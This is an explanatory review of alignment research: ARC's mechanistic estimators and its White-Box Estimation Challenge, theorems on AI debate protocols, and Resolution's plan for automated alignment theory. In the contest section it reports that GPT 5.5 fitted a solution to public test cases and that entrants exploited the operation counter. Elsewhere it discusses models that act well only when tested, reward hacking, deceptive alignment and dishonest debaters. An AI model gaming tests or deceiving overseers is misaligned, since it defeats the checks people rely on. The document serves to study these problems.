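The calculation becomes approximate when y passes through another ReLU, because y is not normally distributed. Treating it as normal, with the mean and variance above, gives an estimated average of 0.627 after that ReLU, compared with a true value of 0.521. Correcting for the third cumulant of y, about 1.28, which measures how lopsided its distribution is, lowers the estimate to 0.595.

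The method does badly with only two neurons per layer. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related terms, so its input is close to normally distributed and a few cumulants describe it well. But the number of cumulants grows quickly with width, and a layer of 256 neurons has 256³ third-order entries, or almost 17 million.

By 2025, the Center had mechanistic algorithms that competed with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then beat sampling on random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They compressed the higher-order cumulants, which made the algorithm faster by a factor of about n, the width of the network. For a fixed depth, reaching a squared error of about ε² takes time proportional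 to n²/ε² with sampling and n/ε² with their algorithm. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that ε² is at most about 1/n².

In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, Wu and colleagues' algorithms outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation.

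The algorithm's advantage was largest for rare events, which were the original motivation. Low-probability estimation means estimating the chance of an event too rare to appear in a reasonable sample, and N random inputs reveal almost nothing about events much rarer than 1 in N. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error under 30%, using about as much compute as N samples. The team also trained one network to imitate another by minimizing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

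Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of width n, using cumulants up to order K gives a squared error relative to the variance of at most a constant times (L/n)^K. At width 256, L/n is 1/64 for four layers and 1/8 for 32 layers, so with K = 3 the conjectured bound is 512 times larger for the deeper network.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

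The Center and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition on this problem in May 2026. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron. Only the final layer counts towards the score. The Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any method, including sampling, although the Center strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Contestants can win the main prizes without providing a proof or an explanation.

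A grading program compares the estimates with averages from a very large sample. For each network, AIcrowd set the score at

mean squared error × max(0.5, C/B)

where C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better, so a program can halve its score by using half the budget, but gains nothing by using less. If a program crashes or exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros. The final ranking uses new networks that no contestant has seen.

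| Round | Submissions in 2026 | Width × hidden layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | from 28 May | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10^10 |
| Phase 1 | 18 June to 31 July | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10^11 |
| Phase 2 | until 17 October | 1,024 × 16 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

Each budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The warm-up results did not count towards the later rounds, for which AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced more than $150,000 in prizes.

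Sampling did better in Phase 1 than the Center had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, and the organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete. This brought L/n back from 1/8 to 1/64, the ratio in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The organizers do not seem to have announced official winners for either phase by early December 2026, although a contestant's forum post gave 15 November as the announcement date.

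The fullest account of Phase 1 is therefore unofficial: *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of entrants' published methods, written with AI assistance. Many of the strongest methods were forms of cubature, which runs the network on a fixed set of evenly spread inputs instead of random ones. Several teams independently built the same set of 66,048 input directions. One entrant proved that, for an idealized very wide network, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights could reduce the proof's measure of error by more than about 0.02%.

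One group, Team Puffi, submitted both a cubature entry, which scored 9.1 × 10^−8, and a mechanistic entry, which scored 1.65 × 10^−6, about 18 times worse. The mechanistic entry was still an advance, with 77% less error on a test set than the third-order algorithm of Wu and colleagues. The team also used mechanistic work to improve its cubature entry, correcting it with cumulant estimates partway through the network, which cut that entry's error by about 18%.

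The best remaining score on the public leaderboard was about five times better than Team Puffi's, and its author had not published the method. An earlier instalment of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, mentions a contestant who found 864 entries with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. A program can rank such entries, but the Center learns little from them until someone figures out how they work.

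AI systems did much of the work. The Center encouraged contestants to use them, partly to see how far the systems could get by improving a well-defined score. Anthropic has had AI agents work on safety benchmarks in the same way. All fourteen of the late write-ups that jamesrahenry surveyed described AI assistance under human direction. One contestant reported using billions of tokens and never editing code by hand, and another listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. None of these accounts describes an AI system that entered on its own.

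### High scores without the intended method

The Center warned contestants from the start that they could hack the program that counts operations. One contestant found that it counted only the multiplications in certain large operations, not the additions, which roughly doubled the computation available. The contestant disclosed the bug and did not seek a prize for the affected entry. Another contestant reported that GPT 5.5 had fitted its solution to the public test cases, which a second model discovered in an audit. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones.

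At the end of Phase 1, the organizers rescored the public leaderboard, and two leading entries whose scores no published technique could explain disappeared. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the official counter. These changes, together with the final test on new networks, should make it much harder to win by cheating.

An honest entry can win without advancing the Center's purpose, because the score rewards accuracy on the average outputs of random networks, where clever sampling works well. The Center needs methods for cases in which sampling fails. A well-chosen set of 66,048 inputs gives a good estimate of an average, but it would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion catastrophe. It would do no better at catching a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves well during the test.

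The organizers expect mechanistic methods to overtake this kind of sampling eventually. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) identifies the most promising idea as spending more computation on the directions in which a layer's values vary most, because there are fewer of these as a network gets deeper. Adding more and more higher cumulants is not enough, since the estimates improve at first and then diverge. A scoring rule closer to the purpose might score estimates of the probability of rare events, but the reference answers would be harder to obtain, because the contest gets them by sampling.

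The Alignment Research Center currently relies on human judgment to reward the methods it wants. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. The Center decides at its own discretion, mainly from the entrants' write-ups. It is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or AI-written code that nobody can understand.

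### The search for a formal meaning of "mechanistic"

The Center needs judges to decide whether an estimator is mechanistic, because no program can test for this. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find a formal substitute. The squared error of random sampling falls in proportion to 1/N, so the sum of the errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. Hilton and colleagues conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to keep the total finite. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite total, which is a formal property.

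After about six months, when the researchers were about to release their work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It refutes only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up values of a random function. Disproving the version about computing time might require a further assumption, but Hilton and colleagues think that version is very likely false too. They also studied the counterexample closely enough to be confident that it exposes a real obstacle rather than exploiting a loophole in the wording.

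The substitute was also flawed because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread inputs much as the leading contest entries did, often have a finite total without being mechanistic. An AI system told to search for a method with this property could have returned one of them as a full solution. The researchers still find the property a helpful goal to give AI systems in some cases, but they no longer prioritize this line of work.

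The Center's researchers had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. They now consider this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. The Center has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. The refutation only slightly lowered its confidence in the matching sampling principle itself, which still contains an undefined word.

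Winer concedes that the Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and one of his examples shows why banning random sampling would not provide one. The task is to estimate the average, over all numbers up to 2^30, of a function that is +1 when a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 random numbers give an average of 0.02. A sampling estimator uses 0.02 as its estimate for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator may use the same 1,000 numbers, but it keeps its default guess of zero for all the others, so its estimate is about 0.00000002. The two methods differ only in what they assume about the untested numbers, so a checker that looked for random choices in the code would reject both.

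### The missing parts of the plan

Even a perfect estimator for random networks would be only one part of the Center's plan. Winer lists four necessary ingredients and an optional one:

- estimators for many kinds of computation
- tools that identify structure as training adds it to a network and turn it into advice for the estimators
- a way to handle real-world inputs
- a mathematical description of what to align the model to
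- mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks good for the right reasons

The Center has made the most progress on the estimators. Finding structure in trained networks is much harder, and the Center has tried it on very small models. Hilton (2026) reported in *AlgZoo* that the largest trained model the Center more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest model it had put substantial effort into had 432, and it did not succeed in understanding it. A Phase 2 contest network has about 16.8 million parameters, but its weights are random, so it contains no learned structure.

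Real-world inputs raise a different difficulty, because reasoning about a network can't reveal how often users ask for homework help. Winer would allow sampling of the world but not of the model, because training has heavily optimized the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized users' questions that way. The Center has spent very little time on this part, though Winer thinks it now consists of well-bounded technical questions.

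Mechanistic anomaly detection is much less developed. Suppose a model usually gets a good score by doing its task, but on one input it gets the same score by tampering with the measurement. A detector would flag that a different mechanism had produced the score. A working detector would deal with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, and with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding other aims. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and Winer cannot say how it would work. The Center has mostly put it aside while it studies why models perform well.

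Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what to align a model to. The Center's plan needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world, though the function can be very slow to compute. No short list of rules captures morality well, so Winer favours an AI system that helps users with their current preferences and leaves hard questions to their future judgment. The function would then have to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that only persuade the user that the world has improved. The Center has not written such a function, and Winer does not expect to be able to test methods for this part of the agenda for years.

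## Debate protocols stated and proved as theorems

Research on debate takes people's judgments as the standard for alignment, so it needs no mathematical description of what to align a model to. But people cannot inspect everything a strong AI system produces. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, each trying to expose the other's errors. The judge would only have to settle the narrow point on which the argument ends.

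Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the change, and another objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the second disputes one call to a library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

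Developers would reward the winner, hoping that honest work is the best way to win. Whether this holds depends on the rules of the argument, and researchers have proved theorems about several sets of rules.

### Human judgment as an oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question in a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to represent human judgment. The task is a computation M with T steps, some of which are oracle queries. M could be a written plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with an oracle query about whether a given study has a clear flaw.

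Two provers, whom later papers call Alice and Bob, argue about the result. Alice defends the answer "yes" and Bob disputes it. A verifier with a much smaller budget then decides. When the verifier consults the oracle, developers have to ask real people. When Alice or Bob consults it, they are predicting what people would say from what they learned in training. A protocol, meaning a set of rules for the debate, must meet two conditions:

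- Completeness: if the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the verifier with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the right answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability of a "yes" verdict to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. The honest player must do this in limited time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

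Debate uses two provers because the computations it checks call a black box, which stands for human judgment. A theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. But that theorem's protocol needs the computation's code, which nobody has for human judgment, and the theorem is false for computations that call a black box. The 2018 proposal showed that two competing provers have the same power even with a black box, but its honest prover might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest provers and the verifier all have bounded time.

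### One false step in a million

Suppose the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and M has a million steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and the last entry is her answer. Suppose she has written "yes" when the right answer is "no". Then at least one entry doesn't follow correctly from the earlier ones, because otherwise the last entry would be right.

Suppose entry 618,204 is the false one. It records that people would find no flaw in a certain study, when they would, and every later entry follows correctly from it. Bob runs the computation himself, compares the results and names entry 618,204. The verifier reads that entry and the few it depends on, asks the oracle about the study, and rejects Alice's answer. If Alice had been honest, any entry Bob named would have passed the check.

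Each prover must run the computation once, but the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. The verifier must be able to read selected entries of the record without reading all of it. This ability is part of what the 2023 paper calls cross-examination, which also lets the players question separate copies of each other that cannot communicate.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits a verifier needs to read to judge a debate. In a circuit with 2^20 (1,048,576) gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a faulty gate, which takes 20 bits. The verifier reads those 20 bits, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In general, log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits are enough. Any function that depends on all n of its input bits requires the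 verifier to read at least log₂ n bits, so there is not much room for improvement.

### The main theorem and its costs

People do not always give the same answer, so the main theorem of the 2023 paper uses an oracle that answers each question "yes" with some probability. This gives Alice a new way to cheat. She could shift the probability at each of a million steps by an amount too small for anyone to notice, and the shifts could add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore applies only to computations that are K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other oracle O′ and every input x,

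|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

With K = 2, for example, changing every probability by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than two points. For any problem that such an M solves in T steps, with oracle questions of length l, the theorem guarantees a debate protocol with cross-examination and these properties:

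| Quantity | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Time for each honest prover | O(K² T log T) |
| Time for the verifier | O(K² + l log T) |
| Human judgments | O(K²) |
| Completeness c | 3/5 |
| Soundness s | 2/5 |

Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. At each step, Alice states a probability, and the players draw the outcome at random in a way that neither controls. Bob can stop the debate at any step. In the caffeine example, Alice might give a 3/4 chance that a person would find a flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the verifier asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

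The theorem saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of steps in the computation. Every computation is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but that K is too large to save any. If K is constant, so is the number of human judgments, but that number is enormous. With K = 1, the verifier in the printed protocol takes 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million human judgments on the one disputed question. The theorem shows how human effort grows with the size of the task, and shouldn't be used to estimate how much effort a real debate would take.

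### The Lean proof

Irving formalized this theorem in Lean when the paper came out, mainly to learn the latest version of the language. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), posted on the Lean community's forum, Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The code for the debate takes about twenty lines. At each step, Alice's program returns a probability and Bob's program accepts or rejects it. If Bob accepts, the code draws a random bit with that probability. If he rejects, the verifier's program decides and the debate ends. The programs can query the oracle but cannot see inside it, so Irving could count each player's queries separately.

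Irving did not report any error in the paper's theorem, but the formal version differs from it in three ways. It treats the random draws as a fixed part of the protocol, so it doesn't cover the paper's method for having two players who distrust each other produce them. It uses different constants, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean constants when in doubt. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, while the paper requires it for every input. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in an index of Lean packages, this last difference makes the formal theorem slightly stronger.

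The formalization leaves out memory use and counts only oracle queries as time. Lean has therefore confirmed that the honest player wins often enough, but not that the provers and the verifier can do the rest of their computation within the stated time.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the doubly-efficient protocols with cross-examination, Alice must write out a complete argument, with every step that a person might want to check. This is impractical for very large tasks, so researchers would prefer recursive debate, in which Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one he thinks is false, Alice breaks that one down, and so on until a person can judge what is left. Beth Barnes described a serious problem with recursive debate in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest Alice can break a false claim into subclaims so that both players know one of the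 subclaims is false but neither can find out which.

Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two secret primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly tell that x is not prime, using a test that does not find its factors. But to pick the false subclaim, he would have to know which interval contains the smaller factor, and no known method can find that factor in a reasonable time. With ten intervals per round, the debate lasts about 300 rounds. If Bob guesses, his chance of picking the interval with the factor in every round is about 1 in 10^300. If he picks a wrong interval in any round, he ends up disputing a true statement, and Alice wins.

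In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 paper's protocol, Bob only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains a reward proportional to the size of his error if she has the direction right, and loses that amount if she has it wrong. Each round includes a check that Bob's new estimates are consistent with his previous one, and in the last round his estimate is compared with a human judgment.

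Imagine 100 subclaims, exactly one of them false, with neither player able to tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. If a person judged that subclaim next, she would gain 0.01 with probability 0.99 and lose 0.99 with probability 0.01, so on average she would get

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Bob may also make his estimates depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true, so he can be certain that one of the 100 is false without knowing which.

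The soundness proof extends this to every strategy Alice might use by constructing a Bob whose estimates she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, and who does not need much more computing power than she does. This indistinguishability comes from earlier work on prediction, and Irving (2025), in *Outcome indistinguishability*, announced a Lean proof for one algorithm that achieves it. "Not much more" again leaves out a large constant, because Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about 10^60 for 100.

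### Stability

An honest Alice can use this protocol only if her argument is stable. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The main theorem sets ρ at 1/2.

If ε = 0.1, the probability of a stable argument's conclusion may move by at most 0.05. Suppose Alice has three true subclaims and Bob lowers the probability of each to 90%. If the conclusion needs all three, its probability falls to 0.9³, or about 73%, so the argument is unstable. If any two of the three are enough, it falls only to about 97%, so the argument is stable. Without stability, Bob could deny a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice could not earn enough from his small errors to make up for it.

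If honest arguments are stable and Alice knows the answer to each of her subclaims, then she answers more than a 1 − 4ε share of questions correctly at the Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response. If the arguments are unstable, a dishonest Alice still cannot gain on average, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. They make an exception for arguments that Alice makes stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. The protocol does not check that the pieces are independent, so safety then depends on someone else checking.

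In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her point seems right, because a correct proof in which all 100 steps matter is unstable, so the protocol gives it no better guarantee than it gives the factoring trick. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

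### A sharper theorem and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice gives subclaims and her answer to each. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a hypothesis, and concludes that most of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of catching a false claim. If Alice instead claims that only 50 papers support the hypothesis, a single false claim is enough to reverse the result, and Bob's chance of catching it could be as low as one in 50.

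For the general case, Li and colleagues give each subclaim a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the sensitivity ρ (not the ρ in the stability condition). In the example with 66 papers, each paper has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form one of these sets, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

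With three rounds and ρ = 4, one debate would catch a false claim with probability 1/64. About 300 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it with 99% probability. Checking everything would take 99³ judgments, almost a million.

Bob does not need to know which subclaim is false. The guarantee holds for each question, while the 2025 theorem holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does.

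Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol for these problems can do much better if it uses human judgment only as a black box. Any method that is reliably right needs a number of judgments proportional to ρ^d, counting Bob's checks as well as the judge's. When a conclusion needs all of its subclaims, ρ is the number of subclaims, so the method saves nothing over checking every one. A cleverer protocol of this kind therefore cannot solve the obfuscated-arguments problem for long proofs in which every step matters.

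Chen, Kalai and Xi (July 2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, had reached a similar limit with a different approach. They doubted that developers could count on two equally able systems, one of them truthful, so they looked for protocols with a single prover. Such protocols cannot exist for every computation that consults an oracle, but they built them for computations whose result stays the same when a small share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. The verifier can then check a sample of the answers, with a sample size proportional to 1/ε in the most efficient version. They also covered oracles that are low-degree polynomials, which might describe a database but are unlikely to describe human judgment.

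Most of these theorems therefore require conclusions that still hold when a few judgments are wrong. A survey of the scientific literature fits this requirement, but the 2023 paper's motivating example for debate does not, because it is a legal contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. For such a contract, Alice would have to write out the whole argument.

### Unreliable judges, training and unjudgeable steps

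All of these protocols use the oracle as the standard of truth. The 2023 theorem allows human answers to vary at random, but if most people are wrong about a question, the wrong answer counts as correct. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if people always find claims with a positive tone more probable. Alice writes and picks the subclaims, so she could exploit this. Irving replied that such a bias can make the result wrong even if people judge every step and no debate takes place, and called it a big issue. Chen and colleagues partly address the problem formally by allowing for some wrong answers, but a systematic bias could easily affect more answers than they allow.

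The theorems also describe the best strategies without showing that training finds them. Resolution, the nonprofit that now pursues this work, lists the question of which equilibria training can reach among its open problems, and considers debate useless if practical training cannot reach the safe equilibria. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), an early formal attempt by Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen and colleagues, gave efficient learning algorithms for games with very many possible moves, such as debates in ordinary language, but assumed that the equilibrium answer is correct.

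Lechner, Pathak and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). In their model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and learn it from one verdict per round. The paper measures success by how often Alice's answer is wrong.

In one example, Alice repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and can support her answer with a sound argument or a weak one, but she does not know which is which. The judge always returns the right answer when she uses the sound argument, and returns whichever answer Bob's reply favours when she uses the weak one. If she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time, and Bob always agrees with her, the judge confirms her mistake in every round and she never changes what she does. Always agreeing is still optimal for Bob under the usual measure, the number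 of rounds he loses in the worst case, because no Bob can win a round against a perfect Alice.

Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided. Under this measure Bob has to disagree with Alice, and she gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before settling on the right one. The example is less worrying in practice, because a Bob rewarded for actual wins would probably learn to disagree anyway. But in another example, debaters who are optimal even under this measure can be wrong half the time, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

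The same paper deals with a judge who sometimes errs. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge's verdict can be wrong in k rounds, then in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd, and a randomized strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus smaller terms. With d = 10, a judge who errs in 1% of rounds could therefore lead the debaters to err in roughly 10% of rounds. These results count mistakes by idealized learners who know the full range of possible judges, and they do not show what a neural network would learn.

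The theorems assume that the task breaks down into steps that people can judge. The 2023 theorem covers only work that a person could in principle verify by reading a complete record of it. The later papers precisely define the decompositions they need, but nobody has a formal test for whether a real research question has one. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is also unclear whether a judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

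The honest player also has to understand the subject about as well as the dishonest one. The 2025 paper meets this condition by giving Alice and Bob the same set of basic abilities. Irving expects the guarantee to fail if Alice is a much stronger model, because she could steer the argument in ways Bob cannot follow.

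## Resolution's plan to automate alignment theory

Irving now works on these problems at Resolution, which he and six co-founders launched in mid-2026. The founders came from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applied a statistical theory called singular learning theory to alignment. They first called the organization Sequent, but a friend's formal verification startup already had that name. Resolution says the new name refers to a method of automated proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry that was later the subject of the organization's first large result.

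Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. According to Resolution, the funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years but expect most of their impact to come from AI agents.

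### Why theory might be easier to automate

AI companies can test only the models they already have, in situations they control. Resolution's founders think that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that such tests are unlikely to show beforehand that it will behave well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example from his time at DeepMind. Around 2022, his team had a model that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After the team trained it on some poetry, its answers were still not racist, but it readily wrote racist poems.

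Theory lets researchers use mathematical models to study systems that nobody can build yet. Resolution hopes for a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, and for asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training method, such as debate, makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low given enough training time and data.

Resolution's plan depends on automation because a few dozen people are unlikely to finish this work in a few years. Agents can already run experiments and prove theorems, but they also produce work that only looks like progress. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and their central claim is that theory makes false progress easier to filter out, because an idea then has to survive both a proof and an experiment.

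Suppose agents propose 1,000 training methods, of which 10 work. An experiment passes all 10 but also a tenth of the 990 bad ones, so people have to review 109 methods to find the 10. If a theoretical test also passes a tenth of the bad methods, and its mistakes are unrelated to the experiment's, only about 10 bad methods pass both. People then review about 20 methods, and half of them work. But if the theory and the experiment rest on the same false assumption, the same bad methods could pass both tests, and all 99 would remain.

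A program can also filter empirical research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception, and judged the methods by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI systems. He excludes benchmark design, which he groups with conceptual work and describes as often the hardest part of empirical research.

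Agents can therefore do a lot of empirical work without theory once somebody supplies the benchmark, just as they can prove theorems once somebody supplies the statements. The better argument for theory is that a theorem can cover cases nobody can test, provided its assumptions hold there.

Resolution's founders accept that the assumptions often won't strictly hold. They plan to prove theorems about idealized training and then bring real training as close to the ideal as they can, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks. Guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for any type of learner that could plausibly reach human-level AI. The founders describe their theories and proofs as "toy" and expect that an experiment could increase confidence even in a formally proved result.

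Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that AI systems could reliably supervise their own training as they become superintelligent. The debate theorems avoid this difficulty by making strong assumptions, such as that honest arguments are stable.

The founders also write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems are still worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems to prove. They therefore want experienced people to steer the research, and they plan to gather data that could teach models the same judgment.

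If the work goes well, Irving hopes to show AI companies that one training algorithm gets past a known obstacle and another does not, with a proof and a small experiment for each. The companies would then try the better algorithm at scale. Proving that an obstacle is real would also count as a result. In a public debate in August 2026 (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, Resolution may find mostly obstacles. The founders stayed independent of the AI companies partly so that they could speak out about any obstacles they found.

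### Singular learning theory and Hironaka's theorem

Resolution's first large result, published in October 2026, is a Lean proof of a theorem that singular learning theory depends on. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview with one of Resolution's founders, describes singular learning theory as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. Many settings of a neural network's parameters can give exactly the same predictions, whereas older statistical theory assumes that only one setting gives the best predictions.

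Suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, predicts a × b × x for an input x, and the right prediction is always 0. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then perfect. In the plane of a and b, these settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity, a point where the set is not a smooth curve. By contrast, a model that predicts a × x₁ + b × x₂ from two unrelated inputs is perfect only when a and b are both 0.

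The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room there is around the perfect settings, and a smaller λ means more room. It appears in a formula for the free energy F_n, which is lower when a model, averaged over all its parameter settings, makes the n observed data points more probable. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the formula, which without its smaller terms is

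F_n ≈ n × L_n + λ × log n

Here L_n is the average loss at a perfect setting. If two groups of settings fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning favours the group with the smaller λ.

λ is easy to calculate when the error K is a product of powers of the parameters. For the first model, K is proportional to a²b². Each parameter has the power 2, and λ is 1/2. For the second model, K is proportional to a² + b², which is not a product, but the substitution a = u, b = uv turns it into one:

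a² + b² = u²(1 + v²)

The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect λ. The substitution also stretches areas by a factor of u, whose power is 1. The rule is to add 1 to this power and divide by the power of u in K, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. With 10,000 data points, λ × log n is about 4.6 for the first model and 9.2 for the second, although both have two parameters.

In 1964, Heisuke Hironaka proved that, however complicated a shape's singularities are, there are always substitutions that replace its singular points with smooth ones and leave the rest unchanged. For example, the curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at the origin. Substituting y = tx and cancelling x² gives x = t², which is a smooth parabola.

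Singular learning theory uses the theorem to show that λ exists for every model it covers. But *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes finding the substitutions for a particular model as notoriously difficult and generally impractical. For real networks, researchers estimate λ numerically.

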